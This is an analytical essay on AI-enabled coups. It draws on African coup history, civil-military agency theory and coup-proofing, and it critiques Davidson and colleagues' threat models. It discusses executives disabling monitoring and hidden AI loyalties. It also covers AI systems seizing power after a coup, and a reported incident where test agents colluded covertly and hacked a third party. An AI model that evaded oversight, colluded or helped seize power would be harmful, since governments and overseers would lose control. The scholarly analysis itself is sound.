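The Gabonese example has the wrong year and, by the usual standard, the wrong outcome. In February 1964, about 150 soldiers, gendarmes and police seized M'Ba during the night without firing a shot, while the army's senior officers stayed at home. Ruth First (1970) records in *The Barrel of a Gun*, a study of African coups, that the plotters held power for just under two days. France then flew in troops from the Central African Republic and Senegal, bringing its force in Gabon to about 600, and restored M'Ba to office. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so by their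 rule this one failed. The Center for Systemic Peace, which keeps its own list of coups, gives it the same code as known failures.

Gabon's own forces stayed passive, as the argument requires. But the country lacked the freedom from foreign control that Luttwak considers necessary. A French minister said afterward that France had intervened ten times since 1960 under its agreements with new African states. The 150 men were also not a small group by local standards, since the whole Gabonese army had only about 600.

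The figure for Dahomey is better supported, because Baynham's *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa* (1986) also gives 60 paratroopers. General Soglo, who had himself taken power, was using army units to break strikes. Major Maurice Kouandété disliked this work and turned his units against Soglo. According to First, the army had already intervened in politics in 1963 and 1965, and the unions immediately presented the new rulers with their demands. The 60 men therefore faced a government that had lost the unions' support and could not count on its own officers.

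The figure of ten for Ghana probably counts only the people who started the coup. EAUMF's *December 31, 1981* (2017) gives no number and refers to Jerry Rawlings, a former flight lieutenant, and "a small group of enlisted and former soldiers". In *Ghana's Precarious Revolution*, Brittain describes a spontaneous revolt by rank-and-file soldiers that urban workers immediately supported. Rawlings had also governed the country for a few months in 1979, so the soldiers knew the man they were being asked to follow.

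A 1968 coup in Sierra Leone began with a similar number. Perhaps a dozen men, mostly privates, struck at the same time at a barracks in Freetown and another near the frontier, First writes, and their movement then announced that it had arrested the entire officer corps. A dozen people could hardly have done that alone, but the ranks were furious about pay and conditions, and many civilians wanted the military government gone.

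### What the examples leave out

Rawlings's career shows that the size of the core group explains little about whether a coup succeeds. In May 1979 he and a small group of air-force men attempted a coup and failed, according to *The fourth Ghana coup, 1979*, and he went before a court martial. Less than three weeks later, lower-ranking soldiers freed him and overthrew the government in an uprising he had neither planned nor led. In 1981 he tried again with a small group and succeeded. In 1983 a group of soldiers tried to overthrow him and failed, even though they captured the state broadcaster, according to GhanaWeb's *Why soldiers failed to overthrow J.J. Rawlings in 1983 despite capturing GBC* (2024).

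Davidson and colleagues chose their examples from coups they considered successful, so the examples can't show how often small groups succeed. Many small plots also leave no record. Suppose 100 groups of about ten people plot a coup, 90 give up or get caught before anyone outside the police hears of them, and five of the remaining ten succeed. A list of coup attempts would show a 50% success rate, although a new plot's chance of success is 5%.

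The examples also come from small armies in young states. Ghana's army was larger, and Baynham reports that 500 of its 10,000 soldiers overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966. That is 5% of the army, compared with roughly 7% in Dahomey if its army still had about the 800 men it had in 1963. The same percentages of a large modern army would be tens of thousands of soldiers, but the share of an army that takes part is a poor guide to how many people a coup needs, because units far from the capital may not matter.

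De Bruin's work gives another reason to distrust low headcounts. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* quotes her observation that plotters who coordinate extensively in advance can take power "without visible movements of troops at all". A coup with few soldiers on the street may therefore have had wide support in the army before it began. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, also found that rival security forces make coups less likely to succeed, mainly because they give some soldiers outside the plot a reason to resist.

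### Size and secrecy

Plotters have a strong reason to keep their group small, since each new member might expose it. If each recruit has a 5% chance of doing so, and the recruits' chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* recruits exposes the plot is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each person independently has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that at least one does is 14% for 3 people, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60. The 5% is only an illustration, but with any fixed risk per person, exposure becomes more likely as the group grows. A group that is too small, however, may be unable to hold what it seizes or to convince anyone that it will win.

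By this formula, a plot that 60 paratroopers all knew about would have had less than a one in twenty chance of staying secret. Such plots probably stay secret because most of the soldiers involved learn of the plan very late. In Gabon, one lieutenant whose company was crucial decided to join only on the day of the coup, and told his men they were going on night manoeuvres.

The risk of exposure depends on how many people know about the plot and for how long. Suppose the 5% builds up evenly over 100 days. If three planners know for the whole period, the chance of exposure is 14%. If 150 soldiers then learn of the plot six hours before it starts, the chance rises only to about 16%.

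It is also doubtful that plotters leak independently of one another. Members of one plot often have the same friends, live in the same barracks and are watched by the same police, so they tend to stay silent or leak together. Suppose half of all plots form in safe surroundings where nobody leaks, and half in dangerous ones where each member has a 10% chance of exposing the plot. The average risk per person is still 5%, but a large plot is much more likely to stay secret than if every member independently had a 5% chance of leaking.

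| People who know of the plot | Chance of exposure if risks are independent | Chance of exposure if half of plots are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 60 | 95% | 50% |

This may help explain why some close networks of officers kept conspiracies going for years. Other departures from independence make secrecy harder. Plotters usually approach the people they trust most first, so the twentieth recruit is probably riskier than the third. People who refuse to join also know about the plot and could expose it. If half the people approached refuse, a plotter must approach 40 to recruit 20. If each of the 40 has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that at least one does is 87%.

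Coup plots are often exposed. The political scientist Patrick McGowan counted 80 successful coups, 108 failed attempts and 139 reported plots in sub-Saharan Africa between 1956 and 2001. By his count, more than two fifths of known efforts never reached the attempt stage. The true share could be lower, because governments invent plots, or higher, because some real plots end without anyone finding out.

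Written records endanger any plot that needs them, because they can expose it even if no member betrays it. In March 1983 Ghanaian state radio said that security forces had found incriminating papers in a house in Accra. The Press' *New Ghana putsch* (1983) describes them as a speech for broadcast after the coup, records of money given to the plotters and a list of people to kill. The ringleaders were still at large. This was the government's version of events.

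A warning doesn't necessarily stop a coup. M'Ba's chief of staff told him that an unusual number of troops were outside the capital, and M'Ba took little notice. In Sudan in 1958, First writes, people talked about a coup for weeks, and a Communist leaflet warned of military dictatorship a fortnight before it happened. But warning the prime minister, Abdallah Khalil, would have achieved nothing, because he had asked the army to take over when he was losing control of the government.

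### What AI could replace

AI could reduce the number of people who know about a coup in advance. A plotter with capable AI systems might not need human planners and technicians, and loyal robots could do some of the work of arresting people and guarding buildings. In the simple formula, going from 20 accomplices to 3 cuts the risk of exposure from 64% to 14%.

Most of this gain in secrecy comes from replacing the people who know about the plot longest. Soldiers who learn of it on the night of the coup add little risk of discovery, so replacing them with robots helps little. Planners may know for months, and an AI system that can plan a coup could replace them without robots, making plots harder to discover well before any army has robot soldiers. Robots would instead remove the risk that soldiers abandon the plotter when they find out what they are doing.

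A smaller group of plotters still has to keep everyone else passive. If the 150 men in Gabon had been 150 machines, France could still have sent its troops. The plotters would have needed machines that could defeat those troops, or a way to stop France from sending them.

Using an AI system can also leave evidence of a plot. The company or ministry that runs the system can keep a record of what users ask and what it does, much as the papers in Accra recorded the plans against Rawlings. Suppose a plotter makes 500 requests that would look suspicious to a reviewer, and each has a 0.5% chance of reaching one. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one request reached a reviewer would be about 92%. The real chance is probably lower, because a filter that misses one request will probably miss others like it. But even a plotter with no human accomplices may leave far more evidence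 than one who talks to three friends in private.

The value of such records depends on who controls them. An army officer who uses a company's system can't easily delete its logs, but the company's chief executive might be able to. Davidson and colleagues think chief executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access by arguing that it would make them more productive or reduce legal liability. They therefore recommend security measures that also work against senior executives. An order to switch off monitoring would itself be a warning sign, as long as someone other than the executive had to carry it out or could see that monitoring had stopped.

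### A privately built force

Plotters might also build their own automated force, quickly and in secret. Davidson and colleagues accept that raising a private army today takes many people and is slow and visible enough that the authorities would notice and stop it. They think AI could remove these obstacles by doing more military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and by designing and making the weapons without human workers.

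They have two main kinds of builder in mind. A head of state or senior military official could abuse procurement to create a personal guard. The head of an AI company with a near monopoly could build up a huge civilian industry and convert it to military production when the government challenged him. They consider it riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to set out directly to build a secret army.

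In the industrial version of the scenario, very little is secret until the end. The company has raised trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, and has factories and general-purpose robots on a vast scale, before the government tries to break it up. The chief executive orders his robots to make the small drones that attack officials and patrol the capital only after that attempt. Anyone could have seen the factories, but their military use is hidden, and the chief executive may not have decided on it until the government moved against him.

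Building the industry would still involve many outsiders. Factories need land, electricity, permits, materials and machine tools, and the first of them would need human builders and technicians. The company would also deal with banks, insurers and carriers. These outsiders would not be recruits to a plot and would each see only a fragment of the work, so each would be much less likely than an accomplice to raise the alarm, but there would be many more of them. If each of 2,000 outsiders had a 0.1% chance of noticing and reporting something, the chance of at least one report would be about 86%. A company could lower that chance by making more of what it needs itself, though it would then need more sites.

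Someone would still have to act on the report. Davidson and colleagues point out that complex antitrust cases often take years, that American law permits a monopoly if the company does nothing anti-competitive, and that a chief executive could hide his economic power behind subsidiaries. A government may therefore know how big a company has become and still be unable to stop it in time. This supports the claim that a company could build the means of a takeover, but the argument relies more on the law being slow than on the company keeping secrets.

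In 1977, ten years after 60 paratroopers removed Soglo in Dahomey, about 80 mercenaries attacked the country, by then called Benin, and failed. Warrior Maven's *In 1977 80 mercenaries nearly took over Benin* describes how their French commander, Bob Denard, recruited through vague newspaper advertisements that drew at least 5,000 applicants. Even a force this small needed the help of one state and the tolerance of another. Denard had Moroccan money, an air base in Morocco for training and the tacit approval of French intelligence.

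The two forces were of similar size, but the paratroopers belonged to the state they were attacking, so other soldiers could accept their move as a change of government. The mercenaries came from abroad as invaders, whom the army existed to fight. The governments of 1967 and 1977 also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being an insider. Still, it fits Luttwak's theory, in which plotters use one part of the state against the rest.

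Like mercenaries, a company's drone army would be an outside force. Officers who dread firing on their own colleagues would have less reason to hesitate before firing on a company's machines. The small coups that Davidson and colleagues cite were mainly the work of insiders, so they are weak evidence of what outsiders could do. A private force would have to defeat the army or disable its leaders before they could respond.

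A personal guard built through state procurement is closer to the historical cases, which include both successes and failures. Baynham writes that Joseph Mobutu took the Congo's capital with 200 men in September 1960. According to First, a small and intensely loyal force of paratroopers then made him the arbiter of the country's later crises. In Ethiopia the same year, the commander of the Imperial Bodyguard attempted a coup with the support of the security chief and the police commissioner, but failed. The Congolese army had fallen apart in a mutiny within days of independence, whereas Ethiopia still had an army, a territorial force and an air force outside the plot, and all three moved against the guard.

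## Obedience, refusal and the control of armed forces

Every government depends on its army to obey, but an army strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to overthrow the government. Scholars call this the guardianship dilemma. Davidson and colleagues write that human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and they fear that AI would remove it. Whether AI would remove this check depends on why soldiers normally obey, how often they have refused, and what would replace their motives in a machine.

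### Why armies obey civilians

Samuel Huntington gave the best-known answer in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He saw officers as professionals, much like doctors. An essay in War on the Rocks lists the three marks of their profession: expertise in managing violence, responsibility for advising honestly and carrying out decisions, and corporateness, a sense of belonging to a distinct body. Under what Huntington called objective civilian control, civilians leave military matters to officers, and officers treat politics as outside their competence. The appeal of this arrangement was that it weakened an army politically without weakening it in battle.

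The sociologist Morris Janowitz disagreed about how separate officers should be, arguing in *The Professional Soldier* (1960) that they had to become politically aware and absorb many of the values of the society they served. Both men still thought that officers submit to civilians voluntarily, because of the kind of people they have become.

The outcome of the Cold War is a problem for Huntington's theory. He believed the United States could not meet a long military threat unless American society became much more conservative. American society stayed liberal, and the United States prevailed anyway. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* quotes the political scientist Peter Feaver's objection that, by many of Huntington's own indicators, civilians never adopted objective control. Something other than objective control must therefore have kept the army obedient.

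Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) borrows a model from economics in which an employer, the principal, wants an employee, the agent, to do a job, but their interests differ and the employer can't see everything the employee does. Feaver treats civilian leaders as principals and the armed forces as their agents. Soldiers are *working* when they do what civilians want and *shirking* when they don't. An army that energetically pursues a goal civilians did not choose is also shirking. The Ashbrook Center mentions foot-dragging and leaks to the press as forms of shirking milder than open disobedience.

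*Agency Theory*, an article published by the South African conflict-resolution organisation ACCORD, compares the civilian to a car owner who depends on advice from a mechanic who gains by recommending the expensive repair. Officers who dislike a proposed operation can likewise exaggerate the threat or the number of troops needed, and few civilians know enough to contradict them.

Feaver's soldiers decide by estimating whether civilians will catch and punish them. Let *g* be what an agent gains by shirking, *q* the chance of detection and *P* the penalty. The agent shirks when

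*g* > *qP*

If an agent gains 4 by shirking and is penalized 10 when caught, it shirks when the chance of detection is below 40% and works when the chance is higher. At 30% the expected penalty is 3, less than the gain, and at 50% it is 5, more than the gain.

Feaver allowed for discovered offences going unpunished, because a president may be too weak politically to discipline a popular general. Economists had usually assumed that punishment follows detection automatically. If *r* is the chance that civilians punish an offence they have discovered, the expected penalty becomes *qrP*. With a 50% chance of detection and a 70% chance of punishment, it is 3.5, and the agent shirks again. If civilians would punish fewer than 40% of the offences they discovered, the agent would shirk even under perfect monitoring.

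Civilians can also reduce what officers gain from disobeying. Feaver assumed that officers care about honour, which makes disobedience unpleasant even when nobody would notice. If that feeling cuts the gain from 4 to 1, any chance of detection above 10% keeps the officer obedient, provided punishment is certain. Feaver (2025) put more weight on such feelings in *Right or Wrong*, which revisits an article he wrote almost thirty years earlier. He concluded that his argument had been right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice, and urged future scholars to emphasise strengthening the norms that build trust between soldiers and civilians.

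This model explains everyday disobedience better than coups. Feaver meant it for day-to-day control, such as disputes over budgets and operations, and doubted that it would help much in countries where coups are a real danger. An officer who shirks keeps his gain even if he is later caught, but a plotter gains only if the coup succeeds, and then nobody punishes him. With the same gain of 4 and penalty of 10, a plotter goes ahead if he thinks the chance of failure is below about 29%. That chance depends on what other officers do, so each officer's decision depends on what he expects the others to do.

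*Agency Theory* argues, more optimistically, that the model remains useful in Africa's new democracies, partly because regional organisations can help civilians secure obedience. A president under arrest can't punish anyone, but outside powers can sometimes restore him to office, as France did in Gabon.

On soldiers' loyalty, Davidson and colleagues cite Feaver's 1999 survey of the field but not his *Armed Servants*, and they do not use his model. The word "principal" in their paper refers to the hidden master of a secretly loyal AI system. The omission matters because Feaver's theory separates four things that the phrase "loyal AI" combines: what the agent wants, who watches it, who can punish it, and whether they would.

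### When soldiers refuse

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The Communist Party expelled him, and he went to prison for five years. Other officers led his army into the city, where it was among the most violent units. On the night of 3 June, soldiers from several armies shot their way into the centre and killed at least hundreds of people.

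Xu refused unequivocally, but this stopped nothing because his superiors could replace him. The same thing happened in the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, which Davidson and colleagues themselves cite to show that officials can refuse instructions they consider unethical. President Nixon ordered his attorney general, and then the deputy, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him, and both men left office rather than do it. The third in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The resignations contributed to the public anger that later helped bring Nixon down, but they did not save the prosecutor's job.

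The demonstrators in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 were saved more by officials who did not want to be responsible for a massacre than by a mutiny, although the city is often remembered as the place where East Germany's forces would not shoot. About 70,000 people marched that day, four months after the killings in Beijing, while thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty. The local party leadership asked Berlin for instructions, received no clear answer in time, and pulled the forces back.

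Tunisia is an uncertain case of military refusal. When President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled in January 2011, many reports said that the army's chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, had refused an order to fire on demonstrators. Later accounts cast doubt on whether Ben Ali ever gave the army that order. The police had been shooting demonstrators for weeks. Ben Ali had favoured the police over the army, which was small and rather neglected and had little reason to kill for him.

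Terence Lee's *Defect or Defend* (2015) compares how four Asian armies responded to mass protest. The Philippine and Indonesian armies abandoned their rulers in 1986 and 1998, while the Chinese and Burmese armies defended theirs. Lee attributes the difference mainly to how each regime shared power. Ferdinand Marcos and Suharto had concentrated power in their own hands and promoted favourites, which left other officers with grievances and a reason to welcome the ruler's fall. The army held together where power-sharing institutions kept senior officers reconciled to the regime. Four cases can't settle the question, but the argument fits Tunisia fairly well, and it gives conscience a smaller role than popular accounts do.

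Soldiers have often obeyed orders to suppress protests and uprisings. Burmese troops killed large numbers of protesters in 1988. Uzbek forces fired on a crowd in Andijan in 2005, and Bahrain's forces crushed an uprising in 2011 with help from Saudi Arabia. In Syria, thousands of individual soldiers deserted after 2011, but the units that mattered most to Bashar al-Assad kept fighting for him. Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of people in one day in August 2013 while clearing a sit-in at Cairo's Rabaa al-Adawiya Square.

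But counting these events understates how much refusal matters, because a ruler who expects his troops to refuse may never give the order. The Soviet plotters of 1991 called off their assault for that reason, and the East German leadership's silence in October 1989 may have had a similar cause. A ruler who had tested his machines and knew they would fire would not have to worry about refusal, and he might give orders that his predecessors only considered.

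Human refusal has been an unreliable check, and it has worked best when many people refused at once or when the ruler feared they would. If AI removed this check, a country like Syria might lose little. The established democracies that Davidson and colleagues worry about would lose more, because their officers would refuse almost unanimously.

### Agents that nobody can punish

An AI system has no career or pension to lose, and no family who would suffer from its punishment. A developer can retrain it, switch it off or delete it, but these are penalties only if the system acts to avoid them. If it doesn't, *P* is zero and the condition for shirking reduces to *g* > 0. Threats then have no effect, and the system disobeys whenever its training has left it with any tendency to do so.

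Detecting disobedience is still useful. Catching a disobedient soldier deters others, while catching a disobedient AI system lets its developer correct the fault in every copy. Until then, however, every copy has the fault. Suppose each of 10,000 soldiers has an independent 1% chance of refusing a particular kind of order. About 100 will refuse each time, and their commander can plan around them. If 10,000 identical AI systems all refuse in the same 1% of situations, then on average none will refuse in 99 situations out of 100, and all of them will refuse in the other one. The average number of refusals is the same, but the commander can no longer rely on having most of his force available.

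AI systems could be much easier to monitor than soldiers. A commander can't record everything a platoon says and thinks, but the operator of an AI system can record all its inputs and outputs, and can test it in thousands of simulated crises before arming it. These methods reveal more about how a system behaves than about its motives. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare AI with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and the two looked identical from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement exists for AI, and that methods for reading a model's internal workings are too immature to give evidence all experts would accept.

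Since punishment has little effect on an AI system and monitoring reveals only part of what it does, control depends mostly on the dispositions it acquired in training. Huntington and Janowitz thought that teachers, comrades and the wider society shaped an officer's sense of duty over decades of service. A developer can form an AI system's dispositions in months, and an engineer can alter them overnight with an update. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, so the people who shape these dispositions may not belong to the armed forces.

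The agency problem thus moves from soldiers to the people who train, update and command the machines. Unlike the machines, these people have careers and families, so Feaver's condition applies to them. If a general asks an engineer to install an illegal update, the engineer weighs the reward against the chance that a reviewer will notice and a court will act. The question is then whether the technicians, who are far fewer than the troops, will obey, and who watches them.

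How much protection the engineers give depends on whether their superiors need all of them to cooperate. Suppose five engineers are each 30% likely to refuse the update, independently. If all five must approve it, the chance that at least one blocks it is 83%. If any one of them can install it alone, the chance that all five refuse and block it is about 0.2%. Beijing in 1989 was much closer to the second arrangement. Davidson and colleagues recommend something closer to the first for military commands, suggesting that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only on orders that several people have approved, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. Updates would need the same protection, because someone who can rewrite a system can change what it does without giving it an order.

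Perfect obedience would not solve the problem for everyone either. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* divides its subject into three relationships: between government and military, between military and public, and between public and government. A president is the army's principal but also the public's agent. An army of machines that did exactly what he ordered would end his problem with shirking generals, but it would also help him shirk his own duty to the public, because he would no longer have to persuade people to break the law.

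### Disobedience without conscience

Davidson and colleagues' worst scenarios assume AI systems that reliably do what the people who control them want. The evidence from 2026 is that the most capable systems are not that reliable. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

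Feaver's definition fits this case well. The agents pursued a goal their principal had not set, by means it had not allowed, though they were neither idle nor politically rebellious. Such agents would worry a plotter, whose plan needs secrecy and exact timing. A system that breaks into a third party's computers because it has misread its task could expose him weeks early. About 500 of the agents stayed out of the attack, so even agents from one developer in one test may not all act alike. That makes the example of 10,000 identical refusals too simple, and it makes the plotter's force harder to predict.

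Other evidence comes from simulations. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as a nation's military or foreign-policy decision-maker. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model simulated the consequences. All five escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions remained more common. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve newer models. Some deceived others without being told to, some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not eliminate the problem. These models had no real weapons and may have treated the exercise as a story, so the results are weak evidence of how often a deployed system would do the same, but they suggest that a direct order is not always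 enough to stop a model.

An AI agent's disobedience is no substitute for a soldier's conscience. Ignoring the limits of a hacking test is not evidence that an agent would uphold the law, and there is no reason to expect it to defend a parliament. Unreliable obedience makes AI a worse tool for everyone, including a usurper, but it doesn't give a constitutional government an advantage.

Davidson and colleagues accept that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims. The coup could succeed until the systems took power for themselves. They think people are less likely to try this with a system that is obviously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, so the danger comes from systems whose misalignment is hidden.

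The usurper would be less able than any lawful government to restrain his own AI systems, because he would have removed the courts, rival commanders and independent engineers who might have helped him. Suppose the seizure has an 80% chance of success and, if it succeeds, the systems have a 30% chance of keeping power for themselves. His chance of actually ruling is then 56%. Those odds might deter a cautious man, but an ambitious one might underestimate the 30%, or expect a rival to act first. If the seizure succeeded, the public would lose its government whether or not he kept control.

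### Teaching machines to refuse

AI systems may not develop a conscience by accident, but developers could try to train something like one. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to take part in coups. A military system should sometimes refuse even when a commander insists that his order is legal. This would be a large change, because today's military AI systems are designed only to follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping their use lawful. Putting a secret loyalty into an AI system may not be illegal, so Davidson and colleagues also want a separate rule against helping to do it.

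The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter made a fuller case in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principals but have no scruples about breaking the law, whereas human henchmen fear prosecution and some have morals. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions. They think the case is strongest for agents working for the government, since officials whose agents were willing to break the law could escape many of the limits on their power.

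Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took up a similar idea in the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic observes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands" and worries that AI could make those hands unnecessary. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is among the few things the constitution forbids absolutely. Claude may decline as a conscientious objector, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist the people who legitimately oversee it. General Xu did roughly the same when he refused to march but did not turn his army on the government.

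Anthropic's constitution describes how the company intends its models to behave, but this doesn't prove that they behave that way. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's mainline models. The company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it, and a military system could well be one of these.

Feaver's work raises a serious objection to all such rules. He holds that in a democracy civilians have the right to be wrong. An army serves the republic by carrying out lawful orders even when they are foolish, because refusing them on the grounds that it knows better would mean making policy itself. A machine that judges its commanders might refuse to fight an unpopular war or to carry out a risky order in the middle of a battle. In this respect, Huntington's officer, who stays out of politics, would be a safer model than Janowitz's, who has absorbed society's values and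 may act on them.

The AI system's values might also be bad. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes soldiers as principled agents and revises Feaver's theory to take account of service culture, the beliefs that distinguish the army, navy, air force and marines. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, a review of Jeffrey Donnithorne's book on the same subject, argues that principled agents may be harmful if they have the wrong principles, and criticizes Donnithorne for hardly considering this. An AI system's principles would come from whoever wrote its training documents, and voters would not have chosen the writer or the text.

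Even a system with good principles may lack the judgement to apply them, especially if plotters feed it false information during the crisis. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems usually have much less context than people, and that someone could train them on false claims beforehand.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose one military order in 10,000 is part of an illegal seizure of power, and a system refuses 99% of those orders and 1% of lawful ones. Out of a million orders, it would refuse 99 illegal ones and 9,999 lawful ones, so only about one refusal in a hundred would be justified. Commanders would soon treat refusals as malfunctions and demand a way to override them, which a plotter could then use. If the system wrongly refused only one lawful order in 10,000, about half its refusals would be justified, and officers would have reason to take each one seriously.

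Narrow rules are more likely to reach that level of accuracy than a general instruction to defend democracy. The narrowest rule Davidson and colleagues suggest, which they call speculative, would ban autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens at home. The system would not have to interpret a constitution. Only human soldiers would deal with a domestic uprising, so they could still refuse orders in the situation where refusal has mattered most. But the ban permits force against foreign invaders inside the country, so a usurper might describe his opponents as foreign fighters. It also would not prevent unarmed machines from watching or detaining people.

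Davidson and colleagues also want a hard-coded off switch that humans control and that would work even if the system's training had failed. In Feaver's terms, this would stop an agent without persuading or punishing it. But whoever holds the switch could also turn off the machines that would have defended the government, so the switch needs the same joint control as the weapons.

### Who sets the terms

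A developer can restrict a government's use of AI by contract as well as by training. Davidson and colleagues put some hope in such contracts, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. A dispute in early 2026 tested whether a contract could restrict a government in this way.

Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US defence department in July 2025. The department later wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Neither exception mentioned coups, though someone seizing power would want both capabilities. At the end of February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label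 in court. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted use for lawful purposes, and said its terms also protected against domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

Davidson and colleagues were right in the narrow sense that the government did not rewrite Anthropic's terms. Instead, it tried to punish the company and found another supplier. A government can replace one developer that refuses, much as it can replace one general. Anthropic also lost business and ended up in a court fight, which other developers will remember when they negotiate their own contracts.

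The department also had a reasonable argument. Elected leaders and Congress, through legislation, decide how the United States may use force, and a private company that vetoes lawful military uses takes part of that decision away from them. Davidson and colleagues should take this argument seriously, because company executives are among the people they most suspect of planning a takeover. An executive who can switch off an army's AI during a crisis has power over the government, whatever his motives.

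The two sides disagreed about who should decide what the machines may do, and under a contract the side with more bargaining power decides. If Congress required every military AI system to refuse the same orders, no supplier could win business by leaving out those refusals, and no executive could change the requirement alone. A president could still order engineers to remove the refusals, but the engineers would know that the order was illegal from the start.

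## How rulers protect themselves from their own forces

Rulers who fear a coup have usually put relatives in charge of the troops nearest the palace, built a second army to watch the first, and had several secret services report on everyone, rather than rely on their officers' sense of duty. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Hafez al-Asad's Syria used these methods, and credits them with the long survival of all three regimes. Some of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose against AI-enabled coups, such as buying military AI from several suppliers, also work by setting one armed force against another.

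### Quinlivan's five elements

Luttwak had explained how a small group can use one part of the state against the rest. Coup-proofing, in Quinlivan's account, means building the state so that no small group can do this. He found five elements in all three countries:

- relatives or members of the ruler's tribe or sect in the posts that matter most in a coup, with looser standards of loyalty elsewhere
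- a parallel army alongside the regular one
- several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watch the army and one another and report to the ruler separately
- good technical training for regular officers
- enough money to pay for all this

The parallel army has to be strong enough, and close enough, to fight disloyal units around the capital, but it can be smaller than the regular army and doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. It also needs heavy weapons, a chain of command that bypasses the defence ministry, and confidence that it could win a fight around the capital. In the 1970s Saudi Arabia decided to station its regular army in new military cities near the borders, and put garrisons of its tribal National Guard between those cities and the capital.

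Training the officers most likely to plot can help protect a ruler, Quinlivan argues, because a skilled officer who sees a parallel force near the palace will conclude that he needs several times its strength. He then has to recruit more units, write more detailed plans and exchange more messages, which makes it easier for the security services to catch him. An AI system could do the planning for him without the messages, but he would still have to recruit the units.

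A passive army is no danger to a ruler, but he depends on his security agencies to act, so he is in danger if they are passive. Quinlivan compares rival agencies to sellers competing for one demanding buyer, and this competition gives each agency a reason to be both loyal and active.

### Iraq under the Baath Party

The Baath Party took power in Iraq with two coups in July 1968. Three of the five members of its new ruling council came from the town of Tikrit. The party depended on Tikritis so obviously that in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that revealed their tribe or home town. Saddam Hussein, himself from Tikrit, could still look up members' tribal ties in the party's files. He used this information to put people he trusted in key posts and sideline those he doubted.

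The party at first had a single security chief, Nazim Kzar. His coup attempt in June 1973 was badly organised and had little political support, but it almost succeeded because no other agency was watching him. The regime then created more agencies and kept reshuffling them. One of them, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 members, enough to put agents in every army unit.

The regime also built two parallel forces. The Popular Army, a party militia, grew to perhaps 650,000 during the war with Iran in the 1980s, but it was poorly trained and often collapsed when the Iranians attacked. The Republican Guard was much smaller and better. It began the war as one large brigade, which Saddam had filled with Baathists and, increasingly, men from Tikrit. When he sent it to the front in 1980, he had part of it return to Baghdad to protect the regime.

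By 1986 the Republican Guard had seven brigades. In March 1987 Iraq's leaders met and considered that they might lose the war with Iran, and the Guard then expanded to twenty-eight brigades. Tikrit could not supply that many men. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1% of the population, and men aged 20 to 39 were 13.9% of Iraqis, so the tribe had roughly one man of that age for every 7,000 people in the country. The Guard had to take college students and competent soldiers from many communities.

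This made the Republican Guard better at fighting but less certain to protect Saddam. After the 1991 Gulf War, the regime therefore formed a Special Republican Guard, whose duties included defending him against the ordinary Republican Guard.

The defeat of 1991 tested this system. Regular soldiers returning from Kuwait rebelled near Basra, and within six days the revolt had spread north to Karbala, close to Baghdad. Baghdad itself stayed quiet. Guard brigades had remained there throughout the war, the police stayed at their posts, and the government controlled the food supply. The security services also had good reason to keep fighting, because the rebels would kill them for the crimes they had committed. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived. Saddam stayed in power until an American-led invasion removed him in 2003.

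### How well it works

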